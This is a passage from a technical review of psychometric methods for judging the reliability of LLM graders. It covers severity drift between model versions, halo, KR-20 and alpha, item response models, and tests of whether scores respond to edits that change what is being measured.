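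The human scores for the ENEM essays came from websites where students submit practice essays for correction. The data contain one set of scores per essay and do not identify the raters, so nobody can check how severe the raters were. Sunkavalli therefore used these scores only to set the zero point for severity. Each ASAP essay has scores from two trained raters.

An ENEM essay gets up to 200 points on each of five criteria, for a maximum of 1,000. Llama 3.3 70B, the only judge more lenient than the human scores, averaged 30 points above them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 189 points below them, so the two judges differed by an average of 219 points on the same essays, a gap that does not depend on the human scores. Across all judges, correlations with the human scores ranged only from 0.47 to 0.56, with Llama at 0.50 and Sonnet 4.6 at 0.53, so comparing these two by correlation would not reveal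 how much they differed in severity.

On the ASAP essays, the two trained raters' average scores differed by no more than 1% of the score range, while the 11 AI judges' averages were spread over 15 to 33% of it. A range across 11 judges tends to be wider than a gap between two people, so Sunkavalli also compared standard deviations, and the judges' were 8 to 15 times as large as the raters'. All 11 judges were harsher than the trained raters on all four sets of essays. But *Judging the Judges*, a conference paper that also uses Rasch measurement, reports that a language model matched a human expert's overall severity.

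Sunkavalli's estimates for the ENEM essays resemble the worked case above, with an added interaction:

| Source of variance | Share of total |
|---|---|
| Essays and their topics | 60.2% |
| Judges' severity | 16.7% |
| Judges' disagreement about particular essays or topics | 15.3% |
| Differences between repeated calls | 7.8% |

Given these shares, one call to one judge has a dependability of 0.60. Unlimited calls to the same judge would raise it only to 0.65, but one call to each of four judges would raise it to 0.86. Sunkavalli reports that nine judges reached a dependability of 0.80 with one call and the other three reached it with two. This second measure counts only the differences between repeated calls as error, so it shows that each judge's scores are consistent across calls. Much of the call-to-call noise came from the temperature setting, but severity hardly changed when Sunkavalli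 set the temperature to zero.

Severity was less stable when the instructions changed. Rewording a Portuguese rubric left the judges in nearly the same order of severity (Kendall's tau was 0.89), but rewording an English rubric changed the order more (0.56). Asking for one overall ENEM score instead of five also shifted some judges' severity by more than half a standard deviation.

Severity also sometimes differed between good and bad essays. On the ENEM essays, the judges' scores averaged 62 points above the human scores for the weakest fifth and 216 points below them for the strongest fifth. Part of this pattern is a statistical artefact. Essays with the highest human scores include some that the raters happened to overrate, so almost any second measurement will be lower. Sunkavalli checked for this on the ASAP essays by sorting them by one trained rater's scores and comparing the judges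 with the other rater. The judges still compressed the scale on two of the four sets, but showed no such pattern on the third and the opposite pattern on the fourth.

### New versions of the same judge

All five comparisons between an older and a newer model showed a shift in severity larger than chance would explain.

| Comparison | Change in average ENEM score | Weighted kappa with human scores |
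|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 | 0.32 to 0.36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 | 0.36 to 0.25 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 | 0.36 to 0.35 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 | 0.18 to 0.33 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 | 0.38 to 0.38 |

The shifts had no consistent direction, even within the Sonnet family. If a school replaced Sonnet 4.5 with 4.6 between two terms, its students' writing would appear to have become much worse. The school could not detect the problem from the correlation with human scores, which rose slightly, from 0.51 to 0.53. Sunkavalli used a single platform, so the shifts could come partly from how Amazon served the models. The platform also withdrew access to Sonnet 4 during the study, before the model could score the English essays.

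Weighted kappa clearly changed in four of the five comparisons, contrary to Sunkavalli's prediction that new versions would change severity but leave kappa about the same. A company that tracks kappa could therefore notice many updates, but it could not tell from kappa whether the new judge was harsher or more lenient.

Another prediction was that correcting for severity would change which judges agreed best with the human scores. Sunkavalli estimated each judge's severity on half of the essays and subtracted it from the scores on the other half. Sixteen pairs of judges changed places in the ranking, but the largest reversal was only 0.029 in kappa, and the test could not distinguish reversals smaller than about 0.11 from chance. Severity might therefore still affect the ranking of judges whose agreement with the human scores is similar.

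Sunkavalli also tested the judges' accuracy by comparing each judge's typical error with the typical gap between the two trained raters. Even the best judge's error was smaller than that gap on only one of the four ASAP sets. Averaging several calls made each judge's scores more stable but no closer to the human scores.

### Measuring halo

Good writers tend to do well at both grammar and argument, so a correlation between a judge's marks for the two does not by itself show halo. Sunkavalli therefore used the Rasch model to predict each mark from the essay's quality, the criterion's difficulty and the judge's severity, then compared these predictions with the actual marks. If a judge's marks for grammar and argument are both higher than predicted on some essays and both lower on others, a general impression of each essay has probably influenced them.

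The correlation between these differences averaged 0.26 for the judges on the ENEM essays and 0.15 for trained raters on two of the ASAP sets. This narrowly met the preregistered criterion for saying that judges had more halo than people. But the judges and the people had marked different essays on different criteria. When Sunkavalli had the judges mark the same ASAP essays on the same criteria as the people, the result reversed:

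| ASAP set | Median judge | Two trained raters |
|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Set 8 | 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

In the first analysis, which did not include the judges, the trained raters' figures were between 0 and 0.26. Because the statistic depends so much on which other raters are in the model, Sunkavalli considers the comparison unresolved. The second analysis was also not preregistered, but it at least removes the reason for thinking that judges have more halo than trained people.

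### What the remedies left uncorrected

After the main study, Sunkavalli ran unplanned tests of several remedies. The simplest was to calibrate each judge against human scores. If a judge averages 150 points below the human scores on a sample of essays, the evaluator adds 150 to its later scores. Without calibration, the judges' typical error on new ENEM essays was 191 points. Calibrating with ten human-scored essays reduced it to 167, and using 100 reduced it to 160. Stretching the judge's scale as well as shifting it gave 154, but this difference was too small to be sure of.

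Calibration corrected the judges' average severity but not their disagreements with the human scores about particular essays. With a pass mark of 600, Amazon's Nova Lite wrongly failed 56% of all the essays before calibration and 10% afterwards, but the share it wrongly passed rose from 1% to 16%, so it still misclassified about a quarter of them. Calibration also copies any severity or leniency in the human scores, and the evaluator has to recalibrate when the rubric or language changes. Averaging the 12 judges' scores would not have made calibration unnecessary, because the average was still about 88 points below the human scores.

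To detect new versions, Sunkavalli recommends rescoring a fixed set of essays on a schedule. In simulations, comparing old and new scores for 20 essays detected four of the five version changes at least 86% of the time. Detecting the 19-point change between the two Opus versions required about 100 essays. An evaluator should therefore choose the number of essays based on the smallest change that would matter.

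This monitor detects a change but doesn't correct it. When Sunkavalli recalibrated both Sonnet versions on 100 human-scored essays, the false decline shrank from 133 points to an average of 0.1, although any single recalibration could be off by about 13 points. With twenty essays, the monitor could also miss a change that affects only one kind of response, such as confident mistakes.

Sunkavalli tried to reduce halo by asking for each criterion in a separate call, so that the judge did not produce all five marks together. With six of the cheaper judges and 125 ENEM essays, the median correlation that indicates halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and the correlation fell for five of the six judges. About half of the measured halo remained, perhaps because the judge still reads the whole essay each time and a fluent style can influence its mark for argument. Separate calls also require five times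 as many requests and do not correct severity.

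## What internal consistency and item response models say about a grader

An evaluator needs several judges, repeated calls or human scores to find severity, halo and drift. A company with one judge and no labels might prefer a reliability coefficient calculated from the verdicts it already has. Educational testing has several such coefficients. Zhu checked three and found that none describes the judge, because the same judge and prompt produced every verdict.

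### Cronbach's alpha and the Kuder-Richardson coefficient

An exam board usually gives a test only once, so it cannot see whether candidates would get the same scores again. It can see whether candidates who do well on half of the questions also do well on the other half. Cortina (1993) describes Cronbach's alpha as the average of the reliabilities from every possible way of splitting a test in two. It is easier to calculate from this formula:

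alpha = k × c / [v + (k − 1) × c]

Here k is the number of questions, v is the average variance of the scores on one question, and c is the average covariance between the scores on two questions. If the questions have nothing in common, c is zero and so is alpha. Baker (2026), in *Psychometric Tests*, explains that alpha underestimates reliability unless every question reflects the candidates' ability to the same degree.

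The Kuder-Richardson coefficient, KR-20, is alpha for questions with only two outcomes, so it suits a checklist:

KR-20 = [k / (k − 1)] × [1 − Σp(1 − p) / s²]

For each criterion, p is the share of replies that meet it, and s² is the variance of the replies' total scores. Suppose there are ten criteria and half of the replies meet each one, so the sum of p(1 − p) is 2.5. If the criteria are unrelated, s² is also 2.5 and KR-20 is zero. If replies that meet one criterion tend to meet the others, the totals vary more, and an s² of 5 gives a KR-20 of 0.56.

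When a company applies this to its judge, the replies replace the candidates and the criteria replace the questions. The verdicts form a table with a row for each reply and a column for each criterion. Their variance can come from differences between replies, differences between criteria, or particular combinations of the two. The judge has no variance component of its own because it is the same in every cell.

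The judge's mistakes can still raise or lower KR-20. If the judge misreads criteria at random, scores on the criteria correlate less and KR-20 falls. A bias towards confident replies can make the scores correlate more, which raises KR-20.

### A judge compared with error-free verdicts

The coefficient can be calculated with and without the judge's errors for Zhu's science answers, which Claude Haiku 4.5 graded. Each of the 210 answers contained a random selection of the ten statements on its checklist. Zhu replaced 65% of the omitted statements with sentences that made a different claim about the same subtopic, so the judge could not rely on topic alone. The judge got 4.72% of its verdicts wrong on the 180 answers with usable output.

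KR-20 was 0.522 for the judge's verdicts and 0.523 for the gold verdicts. The gold verdicts contain no errors, so 0.52 should not be read as the judge's reliability. The gold figure follows from how Zhu built the answers. They contained about 55% of the statements on average, which makes the sum of the item variances in the formula about 2.47, and the variance of the totals was about 4.67.

The close match was partly a coincidence. When Zhu added random errors to the gold verdicts at the judge's own rates, KR-20 fell to an average of 0.470. Haiku's actual errors clustered in particular questions and answers, which brought the coefficient back up. The 95% interval for the difference between the two coefficients runs from −0.073 to 0.074, so the comparison does not show that errors leave KR-20 unchanged.

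Zhu then simulated sets of answers that varied by different amounts. In the least varied set, every answer had a 50% chance of containing each statement, and in the most varied set that chance ranged from 10% to 90% across answers. With the judge's error rate fixed at 4.72%, the average KR-20 rose from 0.01 to 0.68 as the answers became more varied. Raising the error rate from zero to 5% in the most varied set lowered KR-20 by only 0.04. In one pair of simulations, a judge that was wrong 20% of the time had a KR-20 of 0.457 on the most varied set, slightly higher than the 0.451 for a judge that was wrong 10% of the time on a less varied set.

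Feuer and colleagues (2025) compared several judges' alphas on the same replies, which removes the effect of the choice of replies. The comparison still might not rank the judges by accuracy, because clustered errors can raise alpha.

Alpha can also be misleading when an evaluator calculates it across repeated runs of one judge, which vary only the randomness in the judge's output. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) reports an alpha of 0.995 across such runs and takes this as support for using the judge to measure coordination between sellers. In an earlier pilot by Zhu, a judge gave each of 20 answers the same score in two runs, so alpha would have been 1 however many mistakes the judge repeated.

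### Two statistics that look like accuracy

If the company uses its judge to pass or fail replies, it needs to know how often those decisions are correct. The dependability index at a pass mark and Livingston-Lewis accuracy both seem to measure this without gold labels. Both treat the criteria on the checklist as a sample from a larger set of possible criteria. A reply's true score is the share of that larger set it would meet.

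The dependability index for a pass mark λ is a ratio of squared distances:

Φ(λ) = average of (true share − λ)² / average of (observed share − λ)²

The index is not the proportion of pass/fail decisions that are correct. Suppose every reply would meet 60% of all possible criteria and the pass mark is 50%, so every reply should pass. With ten randomly chosen criteria and a perfect grader, the share that a reply meets has a variance of 0.024 (0.6 × 0.4 / 10). The squared distance between 60% and the pass mark is 0.01, so the index is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.024), or 0.29. But 83% of the replies would meet at least five of the ten criteria and correctly pass.

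Livingston-Lewis accuracy estimates the probability that a reply's result matches the result its true score would give. In this example it would be 83%. The other 17% of replies fail because they happen not to meet enough of the ten criteria, even though the grader makes no mistakes. This estimate is useful to an exam board that wants to know whether a candidate would still pass with different questions, but it doesn't show a company that has settled on its ten criteria whether the grader applied them correctly.

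Zhu calculated both statistics from the judge's verdicts and from the gold verdicts:

| Pass mark (of 10) | Judge's accuracy against gold | Φ(λ): judge | Φ(λ): gold | Livingston-Lewis: judge | Livingston-Lewis: gold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.961 | 0.741 | 0.676 | 0.882 | 0.846 |
| 5 | 0.928 | 0.600 | 0.543 | 0.812 | 0.781 |
| 6 | 0.900 | 0.516 | 0.541 | 0.759 | 0.750 |
| 7 | 0.917 | 0.608 | 0.673 | 0.750 | 0.769 |

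Every decision based on the gold verdicts is correct by construction, but neither statistic is close to 1 for them. At pass marks of 4 and 5, both statistics are higher for the judge than for the gold verdicts.

At a pass mark of 5, the grader's accuracy against gold labels is 0.928 if the company excludes the 30 answers without usable verdicts, but 0.795 if it counts them as errors.

### Item response theory

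Alpha summarises a whole test in one number. Item response theory instead models each answer, using the candidate's ability θ and the question's difficulty b. In the Rasch model, its simplest version, the probability of a correct answer is:

P(correct) = 1 / [1 + exp(−(θ − b))]

A candidate whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly, and one whose ability is one unit above it has a 73% chance. The many-facet model that Sunkavalli used also includes the rater's severity.

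An investigator can estimate how good a grader is by treating graders as the test-takers in an item response model. In *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) had 17 open-weight models label students' science answers and counted a label as correct if it matched the experts'. Here θ is the model's ability as a grader and b is how hard the student's answer is to grade. On the hardest fifth of the answers in one dataset, Gemma 3 12B got 16.6% right and Llama 3.1 8B got 2.1%. As answers became harder to grade, the models more often mislabeled them "partially correct".

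These models' mistakes determined which answers counted as hard, so their low accuracy on the hardest fifth is unsurprising. The differences between the models are more informative. Human raters may find different cases hard, as Cong, Hahn and colleagues found in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) when they compared ratings of news summaries.

### Four wordings of one prompt

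Choi and colleagues apply item response theory without gold labels in the first of their two phases. They treat the replies as the candidates and different wordings of the judge's prompt as the questions. Because judges give ratings on a scale, they use the graded response model, which Samejima published in 1969:

P(rating ≥ k) = 1 / [1 + exp(−α(θ − βₖ))]

θ is the reply's quality as the judge perceives it, and βₖ is the quality at which a rating of k or higher becomes more likely than not. The discrimination α determines how sharply the wording separates good replies from bad ones. Each wording has its own α and thresholds, but a reply has the same θ under all of them.

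Suppose the threshold for a rating of 4 is 0.5. With α at 2, a reply with a quality of 1 has a 73% chance of getting at least a 4, and one with a quality of −1 has a 5% chance. With α at 0.5, the chances are 56% and 32%, so a rating is much weaker evidence of which reply is better. The probability of exactly 4 is the probability of at least 4 minus the probability of at least 5. If the threshold for a 5 is 1.5 and α is 2, the better reply has a 46% chance of getting exactly a 4 (0.73 − 0.27).

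Choi and colleagues made three variants of the original prompt. One had typing errors in a few words, one had extra line breaks, and one replaced five verbs or adjectives with synonyms. They set the temperature to zero and tested seven judges on 20 criteria for summaries, dialogue, images and answers to user queries.

Their first phase measures stability with two statistics. To calculate prompt consistency, C_V, they group the replies by rating, find the variance of θ within each group, and average these variances. They do this for each wording, then divide the standard deviation of the four averages by their mean. C_V should be no more than 0.10. Marginal reliability, ρ, should be at least 0.7:

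ρ = variance of the estimated θ / (variance of the estimated θ + average squared uncertainty of the estimates)

The table gives one criterion each for summaries, dialogue and images:

| Judge | Summary consistency: C_V | ρ | Dialogue understandability: C_V | ρ | Image quality: C_V | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.07 | 0.55 | 0.18 | 0.39 | 1.11 | 0.94 |
| GPT-4o | 0.05 | 0.91 | 0.16 | 0.48 | 0.30 | 0.96 |
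| GPT-4o mini | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.94 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.08 | 0.66 | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.47 | 0.94 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.21 | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.92 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.07 | 0.78 | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.83 |

Only about 15 of the 140 combinations of judge and criterion met both thresholds. GPT-4o accounted for six of them and Qwen3 30B for none. No judge met both on any image criterion.

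More detailed definitions of the criteria lowered the average C_V on dialogue for all seven judges. Asking for step-by-step reasoning as well had mixed effects, and GPT-4o mini's average rose from 0.15 to 0.33.

Scores can change even when C_V is low. If a new wording lowered every rating by one point, the groups of replies and C_V would stay the same, but many replies might now fail. The shift would appear in the fitted thresholds, so an evaluator should examine those too.

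The high values for images may also come partly from the scale, which had 11 points for the image criteria and at most five for the text criteria. When Choi and colleagues lengthened the dialogue scales from five points to seven, the average C_V rose for five of the seven judges.

### Comparing the judge's scale with people's

The second phase compares the judge with human raters. The researchers intend it for judges that pass the first phase, but they report results for all seven. For one measure, they calculate the gap in θ between the typical reply given the highest rating and the typical reply given the lowest, then divide the judge's gap by the human raters' gap. This ratio was nearly always above 1 and reached 4.40 for one image criterion.

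The other measure, the Wasserstein distance, is the average distance the judge's θ values would have to move to reproduce the distribution of the human ones. It doesn't measure whether the judge and the human raters agree about any particular reply. Gemini's distances were similar for the fluency of summaries (0.48) and for how well one kind of generated image followed its instructions (0.45), but its ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.60 for fluency and only 0.01 for the images. The distance is also a poor test of severity, because the item response model keeps the average θ near zero for both the judge and the human raters.

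The most useful evidence in this phase comes from comparing the judge's θ with the human score for the same item. θ rose steadily with the human score for coherence in summaries, but levelled off or fell for the quality of some edited images. Choi and colleagues conclude that rescaling might bring text judges' scores closer to human scores, but that image judges may be measuring a different construct.

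### Does a reliability below 0.7 disqualify a judge?

Choi and colleagues write that a model with low reliability (ρ) "lacks fundamental capability to serve as a judge". Zhu objects that ρ also depends on how much the replies differ in quality. If the judge's estimates have an error variance of 1 and the replies' quality has a variance of 4, ρ is 4/5, or 0.80. If the replies are more similar, with a variance of 1, ρ falls to 1/2, or 0.50, although the judge is no less precise.

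Choi and colleagues' own results support this objection. All seven judges failed on understandability in dialogue, which they could rate only 0 or 1. On three other dialogue criteria, changing the scale from three points to five raised ρ from 0.57–0.87 to 0.90–0.95. The models were the same, so a low ρ on the shorter scale was not evidence that they lacked a fundamental ability. Choi and colleagues recommend changing the scale when ρ is low.

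The 0.7 convention is also a weak guide to how a score can be used. Under Baker's model, a test with a reliability of 0.7 ranks two randomly chosen people correctly about 82% of the time. Baker recommends a reliability of at least 0.9 for identifying the top few percent. *Conceptions of Reliability Revisited* (2015) argues that anyone who wants precise individual scores should look at the standard error of measurement (the typical size of the error in a score) instead of a fixed reliability cutoff.

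Varying the prompt is still useful despite the objection to the 0.7 threshold. Because each judge rated the same replies under four wordings, Choi and colleagues could estimate how its discrimination and thresholds changed with the wording. Zhu's data cannot support such an estimate because they contain only one wording. However, the four wordings differed only slightly, and Choi and colleagues treat a fully rewritten prompt as a new instrument that needs its own test. A company that plans to rewrite its prompt should run that test, since Sunkavalli found that rewording a rubric could change which judges were harshest.

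Zhu proposes having a judge score the same 210 answers under three full paraphrases of its instructions. This would reveal the effect of wording even if the judge gave identical scores on every rerun. But three paraphrases are too few for a precise estimate. In simulations of a judge with no rerun noise, dependability averaged 0.865, and the middle 90% of estimates ranged from 0.67 to 0.99.

Zhu did not carry out this study, and so identified the missing source of variance without measuring it. The results also come from only one judge and 13 questions. The answers repeat the checklist's statements word for word, which probably makes them easier to grade than real replies, so the error rate of 4.72% may be too low for other tasks. The argument about KR-20 doesn't depend on that rate, because the formula has no term for the judge.

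The table extends Zhu's guide to choosing a statistic. Its last two rows concern the checklist and the replies rather than the grader.

| Question | Quantity | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| How often is the grader's pass or fail correct? | Accuracy at the pass mark | Gold labels |
| Which errors does it make, and where? | Rates of wrongly accepting and wrongly rejecting each criterion | Gold labels |
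| Which graders cope best with hard cases? | Grader ability and accuracy by difficulty | Gold labels and several graders |
| Does the wording of the prompt affect its scores? | Variance between wordings, or thresholds and discrimination for each wording | The same replies scored under several wordings |
| Does it repeat its scores? | Agreement between runs | Repeated calls with the same prompt |
| Do the criteria rank replies consistently? | KR-20 or alpha | One set of verdicts |
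| Would a reply still pass with other criteria? | Livingston-Lewis accuracy | One set of verdicts |

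## Testing whether scores follow the construct

A company can find out what its judge responds to by editing a reply and having the judge grade it again. If the edit leaves the construct unchanged, the verdict should stay the same. If the edit alters the construct enough to change the correct verdict, the judge's verdict should change too. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, turn these two requirements into two rates:

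invariance = share of construct-preserving edits after which the verdict stays the same

response to construct change = share of construct-changing edits after which the verdict changes

Suppose a trial with 200 adults found weak evidence that a drug reduces migraines. A judge has to decide whether a sentence about the drug claims more than this evidence supports.

| Sentence | Edit | Correct verdict |
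|---|---|---|
| The drug may reduce migraines in adults. | None | Supported |
| In adults, the drug may reduce migraines. | Different word order | Supported |
| The drug may reduce migraines in adults and children. | Wider scope | Overclaims |
| The drug reduces migraines in adults. | More certainty | Overclaims |

A judge that answers "supported" every time keeps its verdict after the change in word order, so its invariance is 1. It also keeps its verdict after the other two edits, so its response to construct change is 0. A judge that changes its verdict after every edit has an invariance of 0 and a response to construct change of 1. Both judges are useless, and both average 0.5, so an evaluator needs to report the two rates separately.

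The size of an edit does not determine whether it should change the grader's verdict. Deleting "may" changes the correct verdict on overclaiming, while rewriting a whole paragraph might not. The construct also matters, since more formal wording should not affect that verdict but may well affect one on tone.

Most research on judges' biases measures only invariance, for instance by checking whether a verdict changes when the answers swap places. It does not measure how often verdicts change when they should. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) described tests for both before Chen and colleagues wrote that they knew of no earlier work measuring the latter for judges. One of its tests rewrites a response so that it clearly violates the rubric but keeps its topic and structure. Others change only the spacing, wording or length.

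### Seven judges and overstated claims

To build their test, Chen and colleagues had one family of models edit scientific sentences and a second family check that the facts had stayed the same. The judges came from other families. Three human annotators decided whether each edit had changed the correct verdict, because a model might miss the same things as the judges. They compared 478 pairs of sentences without knowing which was the original. The researchers kept an edit if most annotators saw the intended effect, and dropped any type of edit on which the annotators agreed less than 75% of the time. This left 246 construct-changing edits and 96 construct-preserving ones.

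The researchers used a cut-off to turn each judge's grades into verdicts. A cut-off that lets verdicts change easily raises the response to construct change but lowers invariance, so comparing judges at arbitrary cut-offs would be unfair. For each judge, they chose the cut-off with the highest response to construct change among those that kept invariance at 0.90 or above.

| Judge | Invariance | Response to construct change | Wider scope | More certainty |
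|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.917 | 0.561 | 0.629 | 0.500 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 0.906 | 0.447 | 0.474 | 0.423 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.968 | 0.408 | 0.474 | 0.349 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 0.958 | 0.309 | 0.405 | 0.223 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.906 | 0.245 | 0.362 | 0.140 |
| GLM 4.7 Flash | 0.979 | 0.168 | 0.239 | 0.107 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.979 | 0.093 | 0.095 | 0.092 |
| Average | 0.945 | 0.319 | 0.383 | 0.262 |

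On average, the judges missed about two-thirds of the changes that should have altered their verdicts. Llama 4 Scout had one of the highest invariance scores and missed more than 90% of these changes. All seven judges are small or inexpensive models, so stronger ones may do better. The researchers drew the sentences from four domains but don't report results for each.

Every judge was worse at detecting added certainty than wider scope, though for Llama the difference was only 0.003. The average gap was 0.121, with a 95% interval from 0.052 to 0.189. Before the experiment, Chen and colleagues had predicted that a deleted "may" would be hard to detect because it leaves no trace in the sentence. The judges did detect only 21.0% of deleted hedges, compared with 44.5% of changes such as "some" to "all". But they also detected only 23.5% of added words such as "substantially", which are visible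 in the sentence. Deleting the conditions under which researchers had observed an effect also counts as added certainty, yet the judges detected 37.9% of these edits, a higher rate than for two of the four kinds of scope edit. The difference between scope and certainty therefore only partly explains which edits the judges missed.

The average invariance of 0.945 may be an overestimate. Chen and colleagues planned to include two kinds of edit that add length, but the annotators could not agree on whether these were neutral. One annotator thought that describing something more precisely changed what the sentence claimed about it. The remaining neutral edits changed only formatting, formality and word order, so the average doesn't measure whether longer sentences get better verdicts.

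The other rate also has weaknesses. It misses cases where a judge lowers its grade after an edit without crossing the cut-off, and it counts any change of verdict, even one in the wrong direction. The paper's abstract states that scope and certainty respond in opposite ways to pressure for accuracy, but Chen and colleagues did not run the experiment they had planned to test this.

### From overclaiming to other constructs

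The figure of 0.319 does not estimate how often a judge would miss dangerous medical advice, because the edits in this study were deliberately small. A judge would probably notice "avoid aspirin" becoming "give aspirin" more easily than a missing "may". In medicine too, though, invariance is no evidence that a judge's scores respond to changes in the construct. The company with the medical chatbot has to measure that response separately, using edits that matter for medical safety. It could halve the time between doses of paracetamol, or delete the advice to see a doctor if the child becomes confused.

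*BabelJudge* (2026) edits responses to test several other constructs. It shuffles sentences to test whether a judge detects incoherence, alters numbers to test factual accuracy, and removes names to test completeness. It also repeats sentences, which makes a response longer but worse. Constructs such as helpfulness are harder to test this way because people may disagree about whether a small edit makes a reply more helpful. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot measure such constructs.

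Some evidence suggests that the problem extends beyond overclaiming. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,000 HealthBench conversations that kept each reply the same but reversed the criterion. A reply that meets the criterion "tells the parent to see a doctor" should fail "does not tell the parent to see a doctor". The judge reversed its verdict for only 16.8% of the replies written by Gemma and 32.2% of those by Llama.

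These figures may exaggerate the failure. The researchers had Mistral-7B, a small model, write the reversed criteria, and they describe their check of the results only as qualitative. Some reversals may also have allowed a reply to fail both versions of the criterion. If "recommends ibuprofen" became "advises against ibuprofen", a reply that never mentioned ibuprofen would meet neither, and the judge would be right to keep its verdict.

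### Shuffled and irrelevant text in essays

*Evaluation Toolkit For Robustness Testing Of Automatic Essay Scoring Systems* (2020) reported similar failures in neural essay scorers. When researchers added irrelevant lines from songs, speeches and Wikipedia articles to students' essays, the scorers treated those lines much like relevant ones.

Singla, Parekh and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Essay Scoring Systems Are Both Overstable And Oversensitive*, tested three neural scorers that agreed well with human marks (average weighted kappas between 0.74 and 0.78). Shuffling an essay's sentences changed the scores by only 10%, 2% and 3%, and about half of the scores that changed went up. Adding false statements did not lower the scores either. In one example, a false statement at the start of an essay raised two of the three scores by a point out of 30 and left the third unchanged. Two expert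 raters who examined a sample of the altered essays agreed that both changes should have lowered the scores.

The same scorers' scores could also change too much. Adding the words "loyalty gratitude friendship" to essays on one topic raised every score from one of the scorers, by an average of half the scale. The expert raters thought such additions should lower a score slightly. Singla and colleagues concluded that the scores depended mostly on which words an essay contained and little on their order.

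*Beyond Agreement* (Wang, Hu and Zhao, 2024) used more controlled edits and reached a different conclusion. It compared scorers trained on marked essays, including BERT, an early language model from Google, with general language models that received only instructions. One edit swapped 30% of the words in half of an essay's sentences. Another shuffled all the sentences. The table shows the average change in score, on a scale from 1 to 5, for essays from the TOEFL exam.

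| Scorer | Weighted kappa with human marks | Change after swapping words | Change after shuffling sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (trained) | 0.736 | −1.26 | −0.01 |
| DeBERTa (trained) | 0.741 | −1.24 | −0.06 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.408 | −0.59 | −0.42 |
| GPT-4 | 0.380 | −0.80 | −0.29 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.390 | −0.41 | −0.19 |

The trained scorers were very sensitive to the order of words within a sentence, so their scores depended on more than which words appeared. But they were barely sensitive to the order of the sentences. Like e-rater, they could still agree well with human marks because students who are good at one aspect of writing tend to be good at others. The general models agreed less with the human marks but were more sensitive to organisation, which is one of the marking criteria. An evaluator who looked only at kappa would choose DeBERTa without discovering that its scores largely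 failed to measure organisation.

The general models were not clearly better overall. When Wang and colleagues made the vocabulary and sentences more elaborate, Llama 3 70B raised its scores by an average of 1.19 points, about six times as much as it lowered them for shuffled sentences. Language complexity is part of the marking criteria, but this balance would reward students for memorising long words. On a second set of essays, Llama 3 70B's scores hardly changed in response to shuffling. Training on marked essays may combine the advantages of both approaches. GPT-3.5's kappa on the TOEFL essays rose to 0.592 after it was trained on 100 of them, and Wang and colleagues report that trained versions still responded to their edits.

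Neither study establishes how far a score should fall. Singla and colleagues' raters gave only the direction of the change, and Wang and colleagues took the expected direction from the marking criteria. Wang and colleagues also left out relevance to the essay question, because editing the content inevitably changes the language as well.

Walsh and Ivan (2026), in *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, tested whether scores depend on an answer's relevance. They work for Acuity Insights, a testing company, and studied its system for scoring short answers about how to handle situations such as a conflict in a team. The system uses GPT-5 models to look for particular behaviours in an answer and combines the findings in a regression. It gave much lower scores to answers that students had written for a different question. Pasting a second copy of an answer after the first lowered the average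 score from 3.11 to 2.82 on a scale from 1 to 5. With an earlier neural scorer, the same duplication had raised scores by 0.93 points on a scale from 1 to 6. Adding a restatement of the scenario made answers 77% longer but did not change the average score.

A memorised stock sentence about being respectful and non-confrontational still raised the system's average score slightly, from 3.11 to 3.28. These results are encouraging, but the company was testing its own product, and a judge that gives a single overall score may be less robust than a system built around specific behaviours.

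### Benchmarks that surface cues can predict

A judge that misses changes in the construct can still do well on a benchmark if surface cues predict the labels. To measure how well such cues predict them, Chen and colleagues trained simple classifiers on public sets of labelled responses. One classifier used only the length of a response, another used counts of features such as punctuation, digits and hedging words, and a third used short sequences of characters. None of them were given the question. The table shows how often surface cues alone identified the preferred response in a pair, where guessing would be right 50% of the time.

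| Benchmark | Pairs | Labels reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| MT-bench (human votes) | 2,575 | 67.4% |
| RewardBench | 2,985 | 62.4% |
| RewardBench 2 | 5,926 | 62.4% |
| RM-Bench | 3,981 | 54.7% |

Chen and colleagues describe this as 55% to 67% across five sets, but the fifth, HelpSteer2, contains ratings of single responses and has no result for pairs.

According to Chen and colleagues, RewardBench's designers tried to keep preferred responses from being longer than rejected ones, so that a grader could not succeed by favouring length. This created the opposite bias. In the published set, the preferred response is longer in only 40.3% of pairs, so a grader that always picks the shorter response is right 59.7% of the time. RM-Bench does better because it presents each response in three styles, which makes style a poor guide to the label.

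When a surface cue usually points to the preferred response in a benchmark, high agreement with the labels is weak evidence that a judge measures the construct. Suppose the cue points to the preferred response in 67 of 100 pairs and to the rejected one in the other 33. A judge that gets all 67 of the first group right but only 18 of the second would agree with 85% of the labels, yet be right on only about 55% of the pairs where the cue misleads. Evaluators should report accuracy on the two groups separately.

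Chen and colleagues propose subtracting the surface-cue classifiers' agreement with the labels from that of human experts. If experts agree with 80% of the labels and the classifiers with 67%, a judge has only 13 points in which to show that it uses more than surface cues. Some of the same researchers had built a training set that left almost no room for this, because each label followed from how a model had generated the text, and surface cues alone reproduced 99.6% of the labels.

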